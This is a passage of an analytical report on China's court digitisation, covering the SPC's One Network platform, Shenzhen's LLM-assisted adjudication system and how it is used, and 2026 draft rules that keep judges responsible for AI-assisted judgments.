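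Court statistics offer some support. Courts used to be scored on the share of the year's cases they had closed by December, and some responded by refusing new cases late in the year. The SPC admitted this, and from 2023 it counted cases closed within their legal time limits instead. Its new set of 26 indicators also has "reasonable ranges", to discourage courts from chasing ever higher scores. These changes meet part of Fan's objection, but the need for them also confirms that courts adapt to what their superiors measure.

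Jia cites Fan's article when he writes that the platform keeps judges under its "gaze". He regards this as an advantage because appeals and spot checks catch only some mistakes, and courts often learn of the others from petitions or public outrage. Overworked judges also put finishing on time ahead of quality. In his view, a model can check every case before the judgment harms anyone.

Whether Fan or Jia is right depends on the scenario. Lifting a travel ban on time, or checking that a company still exists before entering judgment against it, requires no judicial discretion, and Fan accepts that supervision has real benefits. But one Shanghai model flags cases in which courts repeatedly refuse a divorce without good reason, and the judge has to decide whether a reason is good. A warning might stop a judge from putting off a hard decision, or it might push a judge into granting a divorce that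 the facts do not justify. Fan relies on theory and policy documents, and Jia on the experience of the court he runs. Neither has data on how warnings change judgments.

If a judge disregards a prompt warning of a problem, seriously breaks the rules and gets a case badly wrong, Jia wants the court to investigate the judge as well as the case. The SPC's 2022 opinions on AI allow judges to decline its help, but they are less free to do so if a warning they dismissed can later count against them.

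### The place of AI

Shanghai's digital court used AI mainly to read case files. Language software picked out the parties, claims and points in dispute, and the rest of the system ran on rules written by judges. Jia also wanted software to draft partly standardized judgments in simple cases, and to summarize disputes or assist at hearings in harder ones, but in mid-2024 he described these uses mostly as the next stage. Zhang's report that March did not mention AI.

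In the longer term, Jia expects AI to imitate legal reasoning itself, by establishing facts, finding the law and applying it, and he mentions the ambition of building a system that could pass a kind of Turing test on difficult cases. Because a machine has no personal ties and takes no bribes, he thinks it would make judgments more uniform and easier to predict. But he insists that its answer would remain a reference for the judge, as the 2022 opinions require, and that people must be able to explain and test how it works. Software that reasoned its way to a verdict would be far harder to check than the existing scenarios, which apply rules that judges wrote and other judges can easily read.

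## One national system and AI assistance for judges (mid-2024 to December 2026)

Outside Shanghai, many courts still ran systems that did not connect to each other. Litigants had to switch between websites, and litigating in another region was even harder, according to an annex to Zhang's 2026 work report. The SPC's solution is One Network (一张网), a single platform on which all Chinese courts are to handle cases and office work.

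Under version 4.0, the SPC's engineers had left tens of thousands of local systems in place and tried to link them from above. Under One Network, courts are to move onto a common system instead, which requires more authority and money. The authority came from the Party's Central Committee, which published opinions on judicial work on 14 July 2025. Xinhua's *China issues guidelines highlighting independent, impartial judicial work* (2025) concentrates on their call for Party committees to support courts and record any interference in cases. The opinions also direct courts to strengthen "digital courts" by building a unified system, with all courts on "one network" and one platform. Shanghai had used the term "digital courts" for checking judgments, but the opinions apply it to building a national system. Zhang credits the state planning commission and the finance ministry with strong support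 but does not give a sum.

### What One Network joins together

One Network gives litigants a single entrance for filing, mediation, hearings, enforcement, petitions and the freezing of assets. They can also look up laws there and get an assessment of the risks of suing. The platform connects courts' case handling with their administration and personnel management. If a company is suing or being sued in several provinces, it can gather those cases, which helps courts coordinate related disputes and spot sham ones.

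It also lets the SPC see trial data from the whole country in real time. Zhang wants supervisors to use this to warn judges during a case instead of correcting them afterwards. In July 2026 the SPC cut its performance indicators for courts from 16 to 11, partly because One Network had made management easier, according to its account of the meeting. This does not necessarily mean less supervision, since the SPC also added routine monitoring by the system and told courts to link case evaluations to staff appraisals. Court leaders had already reviewed 14.16 million cases in 2025, about two for every five that the courts concluded.

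By March 2026 the SPC had moved from pilots to a national trial run. By the end of June, courts at all four levels offered One Network's services to litigants, and nearly 700,000 lawyers had registered on its online platform, according to the SPC's *最高人民法院公布2026年上半年司法审判工作主要数据* (2026). How fully courts had adopted the internal system is less clear. In a joint notice in October, the SPC and the National Archives Administration told all courts to handle cases on One Network from start to finish and to keep only electronic archives. But they let each region store the archives to suit its equipment, and tied certification of the archives to each province's progress with deployment, which suggests the provinces were still at different stages.

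### What the SPC's figures can show

In March 2026, Zhang cited two results as evidence for One Network. In Hunan, the share of first-instance civil cases filed online rose by 15 percentage points after the pilot began. In eight areas that had used the system for more than six months, rates of appeal and of applications for retrial were better than the national average. The eight were Zhejiang, Tibet, Qinghai, Sichuan, Henan, Guangxi, Liaoning and the Xinjiang Production and Construction Corps, which has its own courts.

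The second comparison can't show that One Network caused the difference, because Zhang did not say what the rates were before. If 8% of judgments in a province led to an appeal both before and after it joined, and the national average was 10%, the province would beat the average without having improved. Zhejiang may well have started with a lower rate, since its courts had shared a platform for years. A useful test would compare the change in the eight areas with the change elsewhere over the same months. The national appeal rate fell by 2.4 points in 2025, while courts were also expanding mediation and review by court leaders.

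Hunan's figure is at least a comparison of the same province before and after. But a rise in online filing is almost the direct result of giving people a better way to file online, and it is little evidence of what happened to their cases. Hunan is also missing from the list of areas with more than six months' experience, so the rise probably covers a short period.

### Shenzhen's AI-assisted adjudication system

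While the SPC was building its platform, Shenzhen's courts went furthest in putting a large language model into judges' daily work. The city's intermediate court started the project in 2023 with a Chinese AI company and launched the system on 28 June 2024. The court assigned eleven judges to the project full-time, and they worked much like product managers, according to Yicai's *AI参与深圳超60万件案件审理，司法公正如何保障？* (2026).

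The developers took an existing Chinese model and trained it further on laws, judicial interpretations, published judgments, legal scholarship and material from the SPC's case library and question service. At launch, the model had been trained on about two trillion Chinese characters and was about the size of GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model from 2022. The developers have since replaced and expanded the underlying models. The system at first handled only civil and commercial cases but later added criminal and administrative ones. William Zheng of the South China Morning Post reports in *AI helped Shenzhen judges handle cases 50% faster* that it now covers 85 procedures, from filing to preparing documents.

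In a dispute over an unpaid delivery, for example, the work would go roughly like this:

1. **Filing and review.** The system helps staff to process the new case, then reads the complaint, the defence and the evidence. It summarizes the facts and picks out the points in dispute.
2. **Hearing.** It suggests questions for the judge to ask, which the court considers most useful for less experienced judges.
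3. **Preliminary decision.** The judge decides who should win.
4. **Draft reasoning.** The model writes the part of the judgment that justifies this decision. To reduce invented law, the system first retrieves the relevant provisions from a legal database and gives them to the model.
5. **Final judgment.** The judge checks and revises the reasoning and completes the judgment.

Since 2026, judges have also been able to ask an AI agent questions. The agent plans its own steps and bases its answers on the case file.

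Shenzhen's court says that a judge reviews, amends and decides at every stage, so that the machine never judges a case. The order of work supports this claim, since the judge chooses the outcome before the model drafts the reasoning for it. However, the judge may already have read the model's summary of the facts and the dispute, and a summary that leaves out an awkward document could influence the decision.

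By mid-2026 the system had assisted with more than 600,000 cases. Shenzhen's courts handle over 700,000 a year, according to the Guangdong news site Newsgd, so judges seem to have used it in fewer than half of their cases over the two years. The total does not show how much they relied on it in each case.

The court also reports that each judge handled an average of 744 cases in 2025, 249 more than in 2024, a rise of 50%. Courts nationwide concluded only 8.9% more cases that year, so Shenzhen's rise was unusual, and AI may well have contributed to it. But cases per judge also depend on the number of judges. In the system's first three months, civil and commercial judges each closed 48.5% more cases than a year earlier, while the total rose by only 31%, which implies that about 12% fewer judges were sharing the work. These figures don't measure the quality of the judgments.

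### How judges use it

The best independent evidence comes from Liu Zhuang, a law professor at the University of Hong Kong, who interviewed about twenty judges and developers between July and November 2024 and has kept in touch with them since. Many judges resisted the system at first because learning to work differently took effort. Most changed their minds after trying it. An experienced judge who hears company cases told Liu that even careful notes could miss a detail in a complicated file, but the AI did not forget.

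Judges who handle small loans saw little benefit from the model because their cases need hardly any reasoning. Some judges thought it too weak for the most complex disputes, but several company-law judges disagreed and used it for those cases. A court vice-president worried that judges who were good with AI would pull further ahead of their colleagues.

Liu and Li (2024), in *How do judges use large language models?*, describe the basic pattern in Shenzhen: the judge decides, the model supplies reasons, and the judge revises them. They expect this pattern to last however good the models become. Liu has since given two reasons: AI cannot yet judge the facts of a case from complex evidence, and the judge will still be responsible. The second reason is stronger because it does not depend on what the model can do, while the first could change quickly.

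With this pattern, judges may lose a chance to reconsider their first view. Writing out the reasons for a decision may show a judge that the reasons are unsound, but a model can instantly produce a well-organized argument for that first view. Liu calls this an "echo of bias". In HKU Bulletin's *Technology in the Courtroom*, he adds that a convenient tool may make judges less likely to "write and think thoroughly".

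Liu and Li tested the idea in an experiment with real judges and got mixed results. Liu now describes the idea as a researcher's concern that still lacks sufficient evidence, and considers wider use of AI in courts low in risk and high in benefit. One of Liu's reasons is that judges already use DeepSeek and ChatGPT privately, so a controlled system inside the courts would be safer.

### From Shenzhen to the national platform

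In late 2024 the SPC also launched its own language model, named after its legal research platform, Faxin, as Caixin Global's *Legal professionals see a case for AI but it's not ironclad* (2025) reports. Such models are well suited to law because so much of it is public, highly structured text. Local courts meanwhile kept building their own tools. In September 2024, for instance, a district court in Zhuhai started using a model it had developed and trained itself, according to Zheng Xi's *科技企业参与人工智能司法应用及其规制* (2025).

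The SPC turned to Shenzhen for help with whole cases. It set up a joint base there to develop judicial AI and built the functions of Shenzhen's system into One Network. By September 2026, 23 intermediate and basic courts in 11 provinces were piloting them, and the SPC planned to expand the pilot before a gradual national rollout. These details come from 百姓关注's *深圳建成全球首个AI辅助审判系统* (2026), a Guizhou broadcaster's report, which calls the pilot's results "very good" but gives no figures. In November the SPC described the model behind the national application only as home-grown and trained on laws, official rules and a large number of cases. It did not say how the application related to Faxin's model.

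Shenzhen may be a poor guide to how the rollout will go. Its courts had a severe shortage of judges, plenty of money and years of experience with electronic files. Liu points out that some courts in central and western China have lighter caseloads and weaker equipment, and still rely more on paper. For them, the computing power may cost more than the time it saves is worth.

With national adoption, a software supplier's mistake in One Network could also reach every court in the country, rather than only those in one city. Zheng Xi, a law professor in Beijing, argues that technology companies already do more than supply and maintain court AI, and that they effectively participate in adjudication because they process the data and shape the procedure. Zheng wants courts to limit and supervise their role.

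### The official position in 2026

The SPC has been more cautious about AI than about the platform it runs on. In the March work report, Zhang promised to build digital courts faster but to develop AI-assisted adjudication "steadily and prudently". AI must remain an aid, and only judges can bear judicial responsibility. Caixin Global's *Two Sessions* (2026) presented this as a new red line, though it largely repeats the SPC's 2022 opinions on AI. Since 2022, however, models had become able to write much of a judgment.

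The SPC then drafted more specific rules, the Opinions on Regulating AI-Assisted Adjudication (关于规范人工智能辅助审判工作的意见). In November 2026 Zhang chaired two meetings on the draft with legislators, political advisers, scholars, lawyers and officials from central bodies, including the police, prosecutors and internet regulator. Li Xueyao, Liu's co-author, was among the scholars. According to the Supreme People's Court's *法官主导、技术辅助、提质增效* (2026), the participants agreed on these points:

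- Judges lead and technology assists. Judges answer for their cases, and court leaders for supervising them.
- Quality and the public's sense of fairness come first, and courts must never pursue efficiency alone.
- The tools run inside One Network and learn from authoritative, reliable data.
- Courts proceed step by step after full trials, and do not rush ahead to attract attention or be first.

The last point is striking because local courts had spent two years advertising one "first" after another. The demand for quality over speed may be harder to enforce. Only days earlier, digital technology had been presented at a national conference on court work as a way to transform the "productivity" of adjudication, in the wording of People's Court Daily, the SPC's newspaper.

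The participants also asked for changes. One wanted a separate chapter for red lines and prohibited uses, which suggests that these were scattered through the draft. Another proposed ethical tests before a system goes into use, monitoring while it runs and an objective evaluation afterwards. These steps would fill a gap in the 2022 opinions. Others asked the SPC to distinguish generative AI from older big-data tools, consult more front-line judges and bring more AI experts into development. One speaker wanted looser wording in places to leave room for future technology, which could conflict with the call for clear prohibitions.

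On 23 November, Legal Daily still described the opinions as a draft under consultation, and the SPC does not appear to have issued them by early December 2026. The 24-article opinions it published in September 2026 govern lawsuits about AI, such as those over deepfakes or self-driving cars, not the courts' own tools.

### Consistency and deference

Supporters of a national AI assistant expect it to make rulings more consistent. With the case library and question service built in, a judge in a poor county could get the same guidance as one in Shenzhen. A speaker at the November meetings argued that litigants in different regions would then receive equally good judgments. This is plausible where judges disagree because some have missed a provision or a relevant case.

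The argument is less convincing when judges have seen the same law and still disagree. Under Shenzhen's procedure, two judges could reach opposite decisions and the model could write persuasive reasons for both. The echo of bias that Liu describes would then preserve their disagreement and make it harder to notice.

If the software also suggests the outcome, rulings may well become more alike, but perhaps only because judges defer to it. In a property dispute in Kunshan, Jiangsu, a judge generated more than 70% of the draft judgment with one click. The judge said in CGTN's *How China leverages technology to empower the judiciary in the digital age* that the language needed work but "the reasoning and outcome are highly satisfactory", which suggests that the draft included a proposed result. The judge may have checked it thoroughly, but we can't tell from one case how often other judges do.

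Time pressure makes deference more likely. A Shenzhen judge with 744 cases a year has to finish about three every working day. In Suzhou, in Jiangsu province, 655 judges used a similar assistant in 132,000 cases, and it usually halved the time they spent reading files and drafting, according to China Daily's *IT enhances accuracy, convenience in Chinese courts* (2025). Some of the time saved was surely clerical, but judges also need to read the file to catch mistakes in the summary. Making judges responsible gives them a reason to check, but no extra time to do it. As of September 2025, training in these tools was neither mandatory nor systematic, according to the Oxford Institute of Technology and Justice's *China* (2025).

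Courts could fairly easily measure how much judges defer to AI drafts. They could give several judges the same file, some with a draft and some without, and plant errors in a few of the drafts. If the judges with drafts agreed more often but also missed the errors, the gain in consistency would be worth much less.

Litigants could also help catch errors if they knew how the court had used AI. At an SPC seminar in September 2026, Huang Meiling of Unidroit, an international private law body, said courts should tell parties what role AI played in their case and let them challenge unreliable output, as China Daily's *Experts stress key role of AI in judicial field* (2026) reports. Neither proposal appears in the SPC's account of the November meetings.

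Liu would rely on public scrutiny and wants courts to publish every judgment. Courts put 10.98 million decisions online in 2025, about twice as many as in 2023 but far fewer than the 19.2 million in 2020. Publishing more would help outsiders compare how courts decide similar cases, but outsiders would still need to know which judgments a model had helped write. In a recent survey, fewer than one in five Chinese internet users were willing to trust large language models in the justice system.
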